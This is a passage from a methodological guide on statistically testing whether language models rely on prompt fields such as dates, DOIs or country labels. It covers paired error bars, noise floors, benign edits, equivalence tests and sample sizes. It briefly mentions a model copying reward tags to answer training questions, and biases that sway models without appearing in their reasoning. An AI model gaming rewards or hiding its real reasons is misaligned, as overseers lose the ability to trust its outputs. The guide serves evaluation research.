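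Some of this would appear even if the text had no effect, because an absolute value can't be negative and the worst tenth always includes some unlucky questions. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang estimated how much by drawing both sides of the comparison from the answers without text, then subtracted that amount. The subtraction lowered GPT-4.1's instability from 6.5 points to 4.3. They also picked the worst tenth using half of the answers and measured the loss on the other half, which was 23.5 points for GPT-4.1 (95% CI 14.3 to 33.7).

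The changes were also repeatable. When each model's answers on MMLU-Pro were split in half, the changes in one half correlated with those in the other at 0.73 on average. Between models, the average correlation was zero, so if one model does worse on a question, another is no more likely to do worse on it.

These figures may understate the effect of any single text. Δ_i is an average over ten texts, so a question that one text makes easier and another makes harder can show no change. More reasoning seems to help. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step, its instability fell to 1.3 points and its loss in the worst tenth fell to 6.4.

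The added text contained nothing that could inform an answer, so a high flip rate alone is not evidence that a model uses a signal. The experimenter needs to compare it with the flip rate for benign edits.

### A margin of error for the drop

Suppose that 1,000 items go through the true and shuffled conditions, and that 80 go from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. The drop is (80 − 30)/1,000, or 5 points. Because each item appears in both conditions, the margin of error should come from the differences within items, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for comparing two models on the same questions. Each item's difference is 1, −1 or 0, and the standard error is

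SE = √( [ (b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)² ] / N ) = √( (0.110 − 0.0025) / 1,000 ) ≈ 0.0104

That is 1.04 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 3 to 7 points.

Treating the two runs as separate samples would waste information. With accuracies of 84% and 79%, the difference would have a standard error of 1.73 points and an interval from 1.6 to 8.4 points. Matching the precision of the paired result would take about 2.8 times as many items. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a median ratio of 2.15 over 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard.

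The same drop is less certain when more answers change. If 330 items go from right to wrong and 280 from wrong to right, the drop is again 5 points, but the interval runs from 0.2 to 9.8.

McNemar's test uses the same counts to check whether the shuffle had a net effect on accuracy. If it had none, each of the 110 items that changed between right and wrong would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 80 to 30 would be about 2 in a million. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) gives the exact version of the test, which ignores items that are right in both conditions or wrong in both. The test detects only net changes, so 80 changes in each direction would give no evidence of an effect.

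All these calculations assume that the items are independent. Twenty shuffles of 1,000 items don't provide 20,000 independent items, because each question appears 20 times. The experimenter should average each item's results over the shuffles, then calculate the standard error from the 1,000 averages. *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence* reports the spread between the shuffled runs, which shows how much the result depends on the particular shuffle, but not how much it depends on the choice of questions.

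Paraphrases of a question, or several questions about one document, cause the same problem. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller got a standard error three times as large after allowing for questions that shared a passage. A common remedy is to resample whole questions or passages with all their versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

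### Corrupting the signal in steps

In graded corruption, the experimenter alters more of the signal at each step and tests whether accuracy falls as the corruption increases. The usual method is to fit a straight line,

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · (level of corruption) + error

and test whether the slope β₁ is below zero.

Altering the value in a growing share of prompts adds little if each prompt has only one value and the model sees one prompt at a time. If accuracy is 84% with no values altered and 66% with all of them altered, then altering a quarter, a half and three quarters should give 79.5%, 75% and 70.5%, apart from chance. Altering a growing share of the values within each prompt, such as the readings in a fridge's hourly log, is more informative, because one model may lose accuracy steadily while another stays accurate until most of the readings are wrong.

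Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, propose a slope test for deciding whether to trust a language model as a judge or labeller. They gave 20 solved examples to GPT-5 mini and ran each noise level five times. In text, they dropped words and added typing errors with increasing probability. In tables, they added increasingly strong random noise to the numbers. They called a task sensitive if the slope was significantly negative at the 5% level.

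All four text datasets were sensitive. In the least sensitive, a set of film reviews, the fitted line fell by 21 points between no corruption and the highest level. This shows that the judge uses the text, but not which part of it matters. Among the tables, only 49 of 138 classification tasks and 5 of 21 regression tasks were sensitive.

Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that the judge may rely on shortcuts or memorised associations in the insensitive tasks, but their evidence is weak. Median accuracy on clean data was 7.3 points lower for insensitive classification tasks than for sensitive ones, but the 95% interval runs from 3.6 points higher to 18.6 points lower. A judge that is already close to guessing also has little accuracy to lose. The prompts showed at most ten columns, so they may have left out the useful ones in wide tables. Only one of the 17 classification tasks with more than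 50 columns was sensitive.

The count of 49 is uncertain too. Each table was tested with two kinds of noise, and a task counted as sensitive if either gave a negative slope, so up to a tenth of truly insensitive tasks could be counted by chance. The 32 tasks sensitive to both kinds are better evidence. Some labels also don't match the reported p-values. For example, one regression task is labeled sensitive to both kinds of noise with p-values of 0.20.

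A straight-line fit can also miss a real response. If moderate noise lowers accuracy and heavy noise makes the model fall back on a good default answer, the slope may be close to zero even though the model uses the numbers. Plotting the accuracy at each noise level would show this.

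## How large a change must be to count

No universal threshold separates models that use a signal from models that don't. Suppose shuffling the fridge temperatures flips 12% of the answers in the vaccine test. That means little if running the same prompts twice flips 10%, or if rewording the delivery notes flips 12%. Even if the temperatures caused every flip, 12% could be far too few, because the right answer might depend on the temperature in half of the cases. A change can also be real but too small to matter. An experimenter therefore needs to compare the change with the variation between identical runs, the effect of a benign edit of the same size, how much a good predictor gains from the signal, and the smallest change that would matter in practice.

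### Repeated identical runs

Sampling temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its words, but setting it to zero doesn't always make repeated runs agree. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which tested models as judges, a temperature of zero lowered the flip rate between repeated runs from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining flips probably come from the provider's servers, which can round numbers differently depending on which requests they process together. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the probabilities a model assigns to words also vary between runs, though less when they are close to 0 or 1. Measures based on these probabilities therefore also need a noise floor, the amount of change that appears without any edit.

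Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, asked five models to rate the urgency of emergency patients on a five-level scale, then swapped each patient's gender and first name. Before the experiment, they decided to attribute a flip rate (the share of ratings that changed) below 5% to chance. To check this limit, they ran 500 patient descriptions twice through Gemini 3 Flash at temperature zero. Of the 499 usable pairs, 2 got different ratings (0.4%, 95% CI 0.05% to 1.4%). The swap flipped 11.7% of Gemini's ratings, so randomness is an unlikely explanation. The other four models had flip rates between 9.9% and 43.8%, but Young and Matthews did not measure their noise floors. The 5% limit isn't safe for every model, since GPT-4.1-mini has a noise floor of 7.9%.

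The noise floor also has to come from the same set-up as the test. When Young and Matthews changed only the gender, 19.2% of Gemini's ratings flipped. When they changed only the name, to another of the same gender and race, 18.5% did. Oddly, each change alone appeared to flip more ratings than both together. But they ran the single changes through a different hosting service from the main experiment, and seem to have compared the results with ratings from the original service. The change of service may account for some of the flips. DeepSeek-V3.1 ran on one service throughout, and its full swap flipped the most ratings, at 12.0%, compared with 11.0% for the gender alone and 9.9% for the name alone.

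### Benign edits of the same size

Repeated runs use the same prompt, so they can't show how a model reacts to edits in general. Yang and colleagues argue in *Compared to What?* that without this information, experimenters can't attribute a change in the answers to the variable they meant to change. For example, an experimenter can change a patient's gender in a prompt by replacing the pronouns or by adding a line that states the gender. Each version changes the wording and grammar along with the gender, a combination epidemiologists call a compound treatment. If two versions affect the model differently, "the effect of gender" has no single value.

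One solution is to measure how often a harmless paraphrase changes the answers and count only the excess over that rate. One test used 919 questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of the answers of a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters, and paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1% (p = 0.27 for the difference). For a version with 70 billion parameters, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0% (p = 0.04).

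The result for the smaller model shows that attributing the whole 14.9% to gender would be a serious mistake, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. If the two edits flip answers independently, a test with 919 questions has an 80% chance of detecting an excess of about 4 points, so it would usually miss a real excess of 1 or 2.

The paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the edit it is compared with. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of tokens that a paraphrase changed from 5% to 60%, the flip rate on one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. They therefore measured how many tokens each gender swap changed and had GPT-5.2 write a paraphrase that changed the same share, to within half a percentage point. In one 58-token description, the swap changed one token, and so did the paraphrase, which replaced "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense". If 50 attempts failed,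 they kept the closest paraphrase that didn't exceed the target. The matching succeeded for 153 of 157 edits that changed up to 5% of the tokens, but for only 43 of 196 that changed more than 20%.

For each prompt, they calculated how far the answer probabilities moved after the real edit and subtracted how far they moved after the paraphrase:

excess = JSD(original, edited) − JSD(original, paraphrased)

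They then used a one-sided paired t-test to check whether the average excess was above zero. The flip rate has only one value for the whole dataset, so they used a bootstrap for it instead. They resampled the prompts with replacement 1,000 times, keeping each prompt's two edits together, and counted how often the real edit failed to flip more answers than the paraphrase.

They applied these tests to MedPerturb, a published set of 100 patient descriptions. An earlier analysis of it had concluded that changes of gender and style influence language models more than they influence doctors. They ran 120 tests, covering every combination of four edits (swapping the gender, removing it, adding hesitant phrases and adding colourful language), three yes-or-no questions, two Llama models and five measures. After a correction for multiple testing, 5 were significant, none of them involving gender. All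 5 came from adding colourful language on the smaller model and concerned only two of the questions, so they are not five separate findings. The paraphrases for this edit were also sometimes too short, which makes the excess look larger.

Because the method removes so many effects, Yang and colleagues checked whether it was too strict. They first asked the models whether the patient was male. Swapping the patient's gender produced a flip rate 84 percentage points higher than paraphrasing did on the smaller model and 96 points higher on the larger one. The method also detected a much subtler effect in 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, where the models had to name the person's occupation. Making a biography female multiplied the odds that Qwen3-32B gave to "professor" by about 0.6. This rarely changed the answer, because the model usually gave one occupation a very high probability,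 and the flip rate was only 0.7 points higher than for paraphrases.

Per-item probability measures such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence have more statistical power than the flip rate, because the flip rate misses changes in confidence that leave the answer unchanged. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the excess flip rate for Qwen3-8B was no longer significant (p = 0.09), but the excess divergence still was (p = 0.00002). In simulations with effects of known size, the divergence detected moderate effects almost every time in some conditions where the flip rate detected them hardly more often than its false-alarm rate.

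### Is a paraphrase the right comparison?

Yang and colleagues describe the paraphrase as one of several possible baselines, and the choice affects the results. They also tried adding the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" before each description. More of the style edits stood out against this baseline than against the paraphrases, probably because they changed far more of the text than one sentence does. The gender edits still did not stand out. When the baseline was repeated runs of the unchanged prompt, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model had a significant effect, but 12 of those 14 had none against the paraphrases. The two comparisons used different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole difference.

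A paraphrase can also change the meaning. Slightly different wording in a patient's description may make a symptom sound worse, and a good model's output would change in response. The baseline then includes the effects of real changes in meaning, so the threshold for the edit under test is too high.

Most of these measures also ignore the direction of a change. In a reanalysis of 70 decisions about people, such as whether to approve a request, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. But after correction, none of the five measures showed a significantly larger change than paraphrasing did. A label that pushes most answers the same way can have the same average divergence as paraphrases that push them in different directions, so this null result is weak evidence that the label had no effect of its own.

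### A benign edit for a metadata field

Paraphrasing works better for free text than for a field that holds a single number or date. The closest equivalent for such a field is to keep the value and change its format, for example from "2026-03-04" to "4 March 2026". If shuffling the dates flips 12% of the answers and reformatting them flips 3%, the change in values accounts for the remaining 9 percentage points.

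The new format must carry exactly the same information. "03/04/2026" is unsuitable because it can mean March or April. Replacing "7 of 8 correct" with "87.5% correct" hides how few reports the record includes. Very rare formats may test the model's ability to read them more than its general sensitivity. For example, *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) changes the form of dates but keeps their value, and one of its formats is "2023-I-15", with a Roman numeral for the month.

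Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, measured the loss in accuracy from such changes on simple word problems. Five systems built on four models attempted 1,000 pairs of problems for each kind of change. A negative loss means accuracy rose.

| Change of format | Example | Loss of accuracy across systems (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits and words | 12, twelve | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| Percentage and decimal | 25%, 0.25 | −0.4 to 1.4 |
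| Decimal and fraction | 0.5, 1/2 | −0.2 to 9.3 |
| Scientific notation | 8230, 8.23 × 10³ | 0.0 to 11.3 |
| Units | 2 m, 200 cm | −0.4 to 28.1 |

Mistral Small 4 lost 28.1 points, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact power of ten. Converting units is a separate task, so a model that does it badly will change its answers a lot after an edit that was supposed to be harmless. The edited numbers were part of the problem rather than metadata, but the results suggest that spelling out a number is a safer benign edit than changing its unit.

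Changing the format can also rule out a trivial explanation for a large effect. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which five open-weight models were given an older and a newer version of a Wikipedia page and asked about a fact that had changed, such as a hockey player's team. Each version carried its revision date and the date on which someone had collected it. One collection date matched the date in the question, and the other was a day later. Moving the matching date from the newer version to the older one lowered accuracy by 37.6 to 51.4 points on 595 pages, although the texts and revision dates stayed the same.

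To test whether the models were only matching identical strings, Oh and colleagues wrote the date in the question as "January 16, 2025" and left the metadata as "2025-01-16". On a separate set of 128 pages, the swap still lowered scores by 31.6 to 53.1 points.

### Testing whether the changes have a direction

The triage audit shows why the direction of rating changes matters as well as their number. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed almost as many ratings after a new name as after a new gender. But after a new gender, changes that rated the woman as less urgent outnumbered those that rated her as more urgent by 1.57 to 1, while the changes after a new name were almost evenly balanced.

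In *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods*, Yu, Heyman and colleagues (2026) devised a sign-randomisation test of direction for text that is meant to help a model. They inserted text after one sentence of a question's background at a time. Each insertion was blank space, a copy of the sentence, a paraphrase, an explanation by the model itself, or an explanation by a stronger "teacher" model that had not seen the question.

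1. Compute the model's margin on the original question, which is the log-probability of the correct option minus that of the best wrong option. A positive margin means that the model is right.
2. Insert the text, compute the margin again, and record the change.
3. Keep the size of each change but give it a random sign, plus or minus with equal probability. Add it to the original margin.
4. Count how many wrong answers become right and how many right answers become wrong.
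5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 1,000 times to find the range of counts that undirected changes would produce.
6. Compare the real counts with this range. The text passes if it corrects more answers than the 95% range allows and does not break more than the range allows.

Suppose a wrong answer has a margin of −0.4 and the text changes it by 0.6. The answer becomes right if the change is positive, since the margin rises to 0.2, but stays wrong if the change is negative and the margin falls to −1.0. Only changes larger in size than the original margin can flip an answer, and if their signs are random, half of them will on average. Text that helps should therefore correct more than half of the wrong answers whose margins it changes by enough to flip them.

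Across 21 combinations of seven models and three datasets, the teacher's explanations passed in 8, the model's own explanations in 6, and the copied sentences and blank space in 4 each. These counts are too small to show that the teacher's explanations are better than blank space. Even if the teacher's explanations passed in all 4 combinations where blank space did, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.125.

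Some large gains failed the test. The teacher's explanations raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on MedQA from 45.7% to 55.0%, correcting a wrong answer in 14.1% of cases and making a right answer wrong in 4.7%. That 4.7% was above the range for random signs, so the explanations overturned more than half of the right answers they could have changed. They seem to have pushed the model away from its current answer, right or wrong, and accuracy rose because more of the wrong answers were close to changing. The gain on these questions is real, but it is weak evidence that the explanations guided the model towards correct answers.

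The test draws a separate random sign for every insertion point, although each question has about six or seven of them and their effects are probably positively correlated. This makes the range for random signs too narrow, so it is too easy to pass on corrections and to fail on breakages. Drawing one sign per question would be more reliable.

For metadata, an experimenter could run the same test on the change from the blanked to the true condition. In a directed replacement, the test would use the answer that the new value points to instead of the correct option.

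### What the signal is worth

A drop of 2 points may be nearly everything a field has to offer or only a small part of it. To find out which, one can divide the model's gain by the gain of a reference predictor that uses the same field well:

share of available gain = (model's accuracy with the field − without it) / (reference's accuracy with the field − without it)

In the warehouse example, choosing the source with the better record is right in 87.5% of conflicts, compared with 50% for a coin toss, so using the records adds 37.5 points. A model that improves from 65% to 80% when it gets the records has gained 15 points, or 40% of that difference. If other evidence in the prompt already settled most conflicts, the reference might gain only 3 points, and a 2-point gain would be a good result for a model.

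The reference can be a known rule, as here, or a simple model trained on separate items, once with the field and once without. Apart from the field, it should have the same information as the model under test. A reference without the delivery notes would overstate the value of the fridge temperature, and a badly trained one would understate it. The ratio becomes unstable when the reference's gain is small, so any report should give both gains alongside it. Lyu and colleagues scaled the shifts in their country-label study in a similar way.

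In the Wikipedia experiment, the revision dates already determine which version was current on the date in the question, so a reference that uses them gains nothing from the collection dates. The model's loss from swapping the collection dates can't be divided by a gain of zero, but any loss is a sign that the model relies on those dates too much. Oh and colleagues also made the collection dates informative by giving each version the date of the question it could answer. Accuracy on questions about the earlier date then rose by 13.5 to 24.8 points compared with leaving the field out. Misleading dates thus lowered accuracy more than informative dates raised it, although the two results come from different pages and questions.

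### The smallest change that matters

With enough items, a test will detect differences too small to matter. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) recommends choosing the smallest effect of interest on practical grounds, before seeing the data. For the vaccine test, that effect size could depend on the cost of wasted doses and the harm from spoiled ones.

Atta-Duncan set the threshold for a change that matters at 3 points. When the units changed, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell by 2.6 points (95% CI 1.6 to 3.7). The drop was highly statistically significant, but the interval includes values above and below 3, so it is unclear whether the effect was large enough to matter.

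A non-significant result doesn't show that an effect is negligible, since the test may have been too small to detect it. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the effect is not negligible and looks for evidence against that. The experimenter sets bounds in advance, such as −2 and 2 points, and calls the effect negligible only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside them. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, one for each bound, each with a 5% error rate.

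Suppose shuffling a field in 1,000 items turns 50 right answers wrong and 45 wrong answers right. Accuracy drops by 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.97, so the 90% interval runs from −1.1 to 2.1. The drop counts as negligible if the bounds were set at 3 points either way, but not if they were set at 2, because the interval extends past 2. If the true drop is zero and the same share of answers changes, a test with about 2,000 items has an 80% chance of producing an interval within the 2-point bounds. Flip rates can't be negative, so the bounds should apply to the difference in flip rate between the real edit and the benign one.

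The bounds need a justification beyond the fact that the data satisfy them. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points because the gap between its two groups of models was 30 to 48 points, and repeated the tests with 3 and 7 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the narrowest bounds that its data satisfy, but treats them only as ruling out larger effects, not as proof that the effect is negligible.

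### Testing many fields

If an experimenter tests 20 fields that the model doesn't use, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% when the tests are independent. Three common corrections differ in how strict they are. The Bonferroni method compares every p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. The Holm method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. Both limit the chance of any false alarm to 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. With m tests, the experimenter finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 · k/m, and counts the tests with the k smallest p-values as findings.

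If five fields have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.300, one is significant under Bonferroni, two under Holm and four under Benjamini-Hochberg. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for fields to test again, while Bonferroni and Holm suit a claim that the model uses a particular field. Using different replacements and measures also adds to the number of tests. After Oh and colleagues corrected for 60 tests, the losses with the reformatted question date remained significant for all five models.

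Correcting for multiple tests makes small effects harder to find. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searched for factors that influence models without appearing in their reasoning, using a significance threshold of about 0.001 per test. With 1,000 to 2,000 pairs of prompts, it could reliably detect effects of 4 to 5 points. The 52 biases it found averaged 3.4 points, so it probably missed others of similar size. Its estimates may also be too high because, as Patra and Jha point out, effects that survive a strict selection tend to look larger than they are.

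### How many items the test needs

Let d be the share of items that change between right and wrong, and δ the drop in accuracy that the experimenter wants to detect. Kotawala gives the required number of items in a form that amounts to

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (d − δ²) / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size. If 10% of the answers flip between right and wrong and the drop is 2 points, then N = 7.85 × (0.10 − 0.0004) / 0.0004, or about 1,950 items. Of these, about 117 would go from right to wrong and 78 from wrong to right.

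| Drop to detect | 5% of answers flip | 10% flip | 20% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,920 | 7,840 | 15,690 |
| 2 points | 970 | 1,950 | 3,920 |
| 5 points | 150 | 310 | 620 |

Halving the drop roughly quadruples the number of items needed, and doubling the share of flips roughly doubles that number. A pilot run can estimate the share of flips. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) notes that a gain of 3.0 points in one of its comparisons is more informative than a gain of 3.5 in another, because the second comparison has more flips among the same number of items.

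The exact version of McNemar's test needs at least six changed items, all in the same direction, to reach the 5% level. On a 60-item test, six items are 10 points, and *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out that a test of this size cannot detect a smaller drop. The test needs more changed items if some change in the opposite direction. According to *Qistas* (2026), detecting a 3-to-1 split with 80% power takes about 30 changed items.

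Testing ten fields with a Bonferroni correction raises the number of items needed to detect the 2-point drop from 1,950 to about 3,300. When items are related, Kotawala multiplies the number of items needed by 1 + (m − 1) · r, where m is the average number of items per group and r is the correlation of the changes within a group. With five questions per document and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4, which raises the 1,950 items to about 2,730.

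## Why a large change does not rule out a shortcut

A large drop in performance when a field is shuffled shows that the model uses the field, but the model may still use it badly. It may take the answer directly from the field, apply a rule that is too simple, follow the field's value even when it is uninformative, or rely on it in place of better evidence. In each case, shuffling the field changes the answers, just as it would if the model used the field as intended.

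### Fields that give away the answer

The reward tags in Jia and Wu's experiments are an extreme example, since a model could get every training question right by copying them. Ordinary metadata can also reveal answers. A DOI, the permanent code that identifies a published paper, contains no medical findings, but a model trained on the paper may have learned to link the DOI to the study's result.

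Windisch (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, tested this with 250 cancer trials from seven medical journals. Three models had to decide whether each trial had met its primary endpoint (its main goal), which 58.4% had. Windisch first removed parts of the text. He then edited the abstracts to report the opposite result, and afterward added the real DOI so that it conflicted with the edited text.

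| Accuracy (%) | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96 | 96 | 97 |
| Title only | 82 | 88 | 79 |
| DOI only | 67 | 63 | 63 |
| Reversed abstract, scored against the reversed result | 99 | 98 | 96 |
| Reversed abstract with the real DOI | 99 | 97 | 95 |

With titles alone, the models scored 21 to 30 points higher than they would have by always answering "positive". That margin amounts to more than 50 trials. Windisch had to edit only 13 titles to reverse the results, so few titles can have stated the outcome. The models may have recognised well-known trials or guessed from the kind of treatment.

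With DOIs alone, 63% accuracy is hardly better than the 58.4% from always answering "positive", which is within the margin of error. But a model that learned nothing from the DOI would answer "positive" equally often for successful and failed trials. Claude answered "positive" for 63% of the successful trials and 37% of the failed ones, a gap too large to be chance. The models may remember individual trials, or they may use the journal and year, which a DOI partly encodes. Windisch suggests swapping DOIs between papers and inventing DOIs with the same publisher code and year, which would help distinguish these explanations.

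The DOI had little influence when the abstract was also present. Adding it to the reversed abstracts lowered accuracy by about one point for Gemini and Claude, which is two or three trials each. The models ran at their default settings, which allow some randomness, so this is weak evidence that the DOI competed with the text.

### A crude rule applied to the right field

Suppose an assistant answers questions about company policies. Each prompt contains two versions of a policy in random order, each with a date field giving the day it took effect. The travel policy of 1 January 2023 allows €40 a day for meals, and the one that replaced it on 1 January 2025 allows €55. The intended rule is to use the version that was valid on the date asked about, and the shortcut is to use the newest version.

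A test has 100 such questions, all about policies that changed on the same day. Ninety of the questions are about a date in 2025, so both rules select the new version. The other 10 are about 2024, when the old version applied. These are conflict items, on which the two rules give different answers.

The experimenter now shuffles the pairs of dates between prompts. Because the order of the versions is random, this swaps the two dates in about half of the prompts and leaves the rest unchanged. The table gives the accuracy of a model that follows each rule perfectly, first with true dates and then with shuffled dates.

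| Rule the model follows | 90 items on which the rules agree | 10 conflict items | All 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version valid on the date asked about | 100% → 50% | 100% → 50% | 100% → 50% |
| Newest version | 100% → 50% | 0% → 50% | 90% → 50% |

Both models change their answers on exactly the prompts whose dates changed, so both have a flip rate of 50%. Their shuffle drops are 50 and 40 points, and either drop would normally count as strong evidence that the model uses the dates. Without the 10 conflict items, both drops would be 50 points and the results would not distinguish the two models.

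On the conflict items, the model that uses the newest version gets none right with the true dates and half of them right with the shuffled ones. Wrong dates improve its score, which is a strong sign that it follows a crude rule. An experimenter who reports only the total score will miss this improvement because the other 90 items outweigh it.

Ten conflict items are enough to distinguish a model that always follows one rule from a model that always follows the other, but too few to measure how often a model follows each rule if it alternates. If a model gets 7 of 10 right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 35% to 93%. With 70 of 100 right, it runs from about 60% to 79%.

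Conflict items also rule out only the shortcuts they were designed to expose. With two versions, a model that picks the oldest one whenever a question mentions a past year would get all 10 conflict items right. Adding a third version from 2021 exposes this shortcut, because the valid version for a question about 2024 is then neither the oldest nor the newest.

Law provides natural conflict items because a case may depend on the law in force at the time of the events. For *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote questions about German statutes with the help of a language model. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful then, but an amendment that August would have made it lawful. Legal experts rejected questions where both versions of the law gave the same result,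 so all 197 remaining questions about older law are conflict items between "the law at the time" and "the current law".

On the 113 questions that depend on a single provision, three models averaged 0.37 to 0.54 for verdict correctness when working from memory and 0.42 to 0.67 with web search. Their scores rose to 0.48 to 0.83 when a program found the date in the question, discarded every version of the law not in force on that date and gave the model the relevant provisions. The program also supplied legal text that the models otherwise lacked, so the date filter doesn't account for the whole gain. But in a smaller test, removing only the filter lowered scores substantially.

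ChatGPT-5.2, working from memory, got full marks for the verdict on 49.6% of these questions but full marks for the version of the law on only 34.5%. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model can apply the wrong version of the law and still reach the correct verdict.

The low scores don't prove that the models prefer the newest law, since poor memory or faulty reasoning could also cause them. Prior and colleagues call their evidence for this preference mixed. They compared questions set before and after October 2014, and the models scored significantly higher on the later ones only with web search, by 0.20 to 0.24. This test is indirect because the later questions also require a version of the law that is now out of date. Counting how many wrong answers match the current law would be more direct.

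The Wikipedia experiment by Oh and colleagues also includes conflict items, because some questions concern the earlier of two dates, when only the older page version existed. The models were 15.0 to 30.9 points more accurate on these questions when given only that version than when given both versions and their revision dates. The shorter text may explain part of the gain, but the models clearly didn't apply the intended rule reliably. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on company records, describes a similar error. A model correctly gave the current deadline, but gave it again when asked for the deadline before the revision, although the earlier date was in the records.

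A preference for new documents can also affect results before a model starts to answer. Fang, Tao and Chen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, added artificial publication dates to search results and asked seven models to rank them by relevance. The dates moved the average year of the top ten results forward by up to 4.78 years and moved single passages by as many as 95 places. It is reasonable to use the date to choose between two equally relevant passages, but a shift of 95 places is hard to justify. If a system passes only the top results to the answering model, that model may never receive the older document that the question requires.

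### Following a value that carries no information

A model that uses a field well should stop relying on it when the value is known to be worthless. Lyu and colleagues designed their country-label study to test this. They divided 12,770 respondents from six countries in an international survey into separate groups, one to estimate how people in each country answer, another to choose the questions, and a third to test the models.

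The experiment used seven questions for which knowing a person's country had improved the predictions of a simple statistical model, so the true country was worth using. Three asked which groups a person would not want as neighbours, two asked which qualities children should learn, and two asked about petitions and peaceful demonstrations. The main test used 12 people from each country. It included prompts with no country, prompts with the true country, and two prompts that named the same random country. One of the random-country prompts stated that the selection probabilities and the country's relationship to the person were not provided. The other stated that each country had been equally likely to be chosen, regardless of the person.

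They expressed the shift towards the named country as a fraction of that country's difference from the six-country average:

shift = Σ ⟨p_label − p_none, D⟩ / Σ ⟨D, D⟩

Here p_label and p_none are the forecast probabilities with and without a country named, and D is that country's distribution of answers minus the six-country average. The angle brackets mean that the two lists are multiplied answer by answer and the products added up. The sums run over people, and the final figure averages the results across models, questions and countries.

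Telling the models that the country was random reduced the shift of 0.214 by only 0.0003 (95% CI −0.0157 to 0.0166), although a forecaster who believed this would not have shifted at all. But giving the same models the true country lowered their Brier loss by 0.040.

| Model | Shift, random origin not disclosed | Shift, random origin disclosed | Fall in loss, true country | Rise in loss, disclosed random country |
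|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.094 | 0.093 | 0.042 | −0.013 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.122 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.152 | 0.147 | 0.034 | 0.004 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.305 | 0.323 | 0.027 | 0.047 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.397 | 0.363 | 0.061 | 0.006 |

DeepSeek followed the random countries least but benefited second most from the true ones. A model may therefore be able to use good labels without being susceptible to worthless ones, although the intervals for single models are wide.

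Lyu and colleagues set reference magnitudes of 0.05 for the reduction in shift and 0.02 for the fall in loss. The results rule out a reduction in shift of 0.05, about a quarter of the shift, but not one of 0.01. The fall in loss was significantly larger than 0.02 (p = 0.008), but it depended heavily on one of the questions about neighbours, for which the loss fell by 0.144. Without that question, the average fall was 0.022 (0.005 to 0.040), so the true country may lower the loss by less than 0.02 on the other questions.

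It is also uncertain whether disclosed random countries make forecasts worse. In the main test, they raised the loss by 0.011, but the interval includes zero (−0.007 to 0.030). In the separate set of 504 people, they raised it by 0.012 (0.004 to 0.019), but five of the seven questions covered only 72 of the people, because Lyu and colleagues had to correct the wording and collect new forecasts. That set also could not show whether disclosure helps, because the estimated reduction of 0.043 was too imprecise (−0.136 to 0.254).

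The main test was not preregistered, and it used only one way of disclosing that a country was random. The comparison prompt already included a caveat that the country might have nothing to do with the person, so a warning might have more effect when compared with a plain country label.

Instructions worked no better in the Wikipedia experiment. When Oh and colleagues told five open-weight models not to choose a version by its collection date, swapping the two dates still lowered accuracy by 37.9 to 50.8 points, compared with 37.9 to 52.7 points on the same 128 pages with the original prompt.

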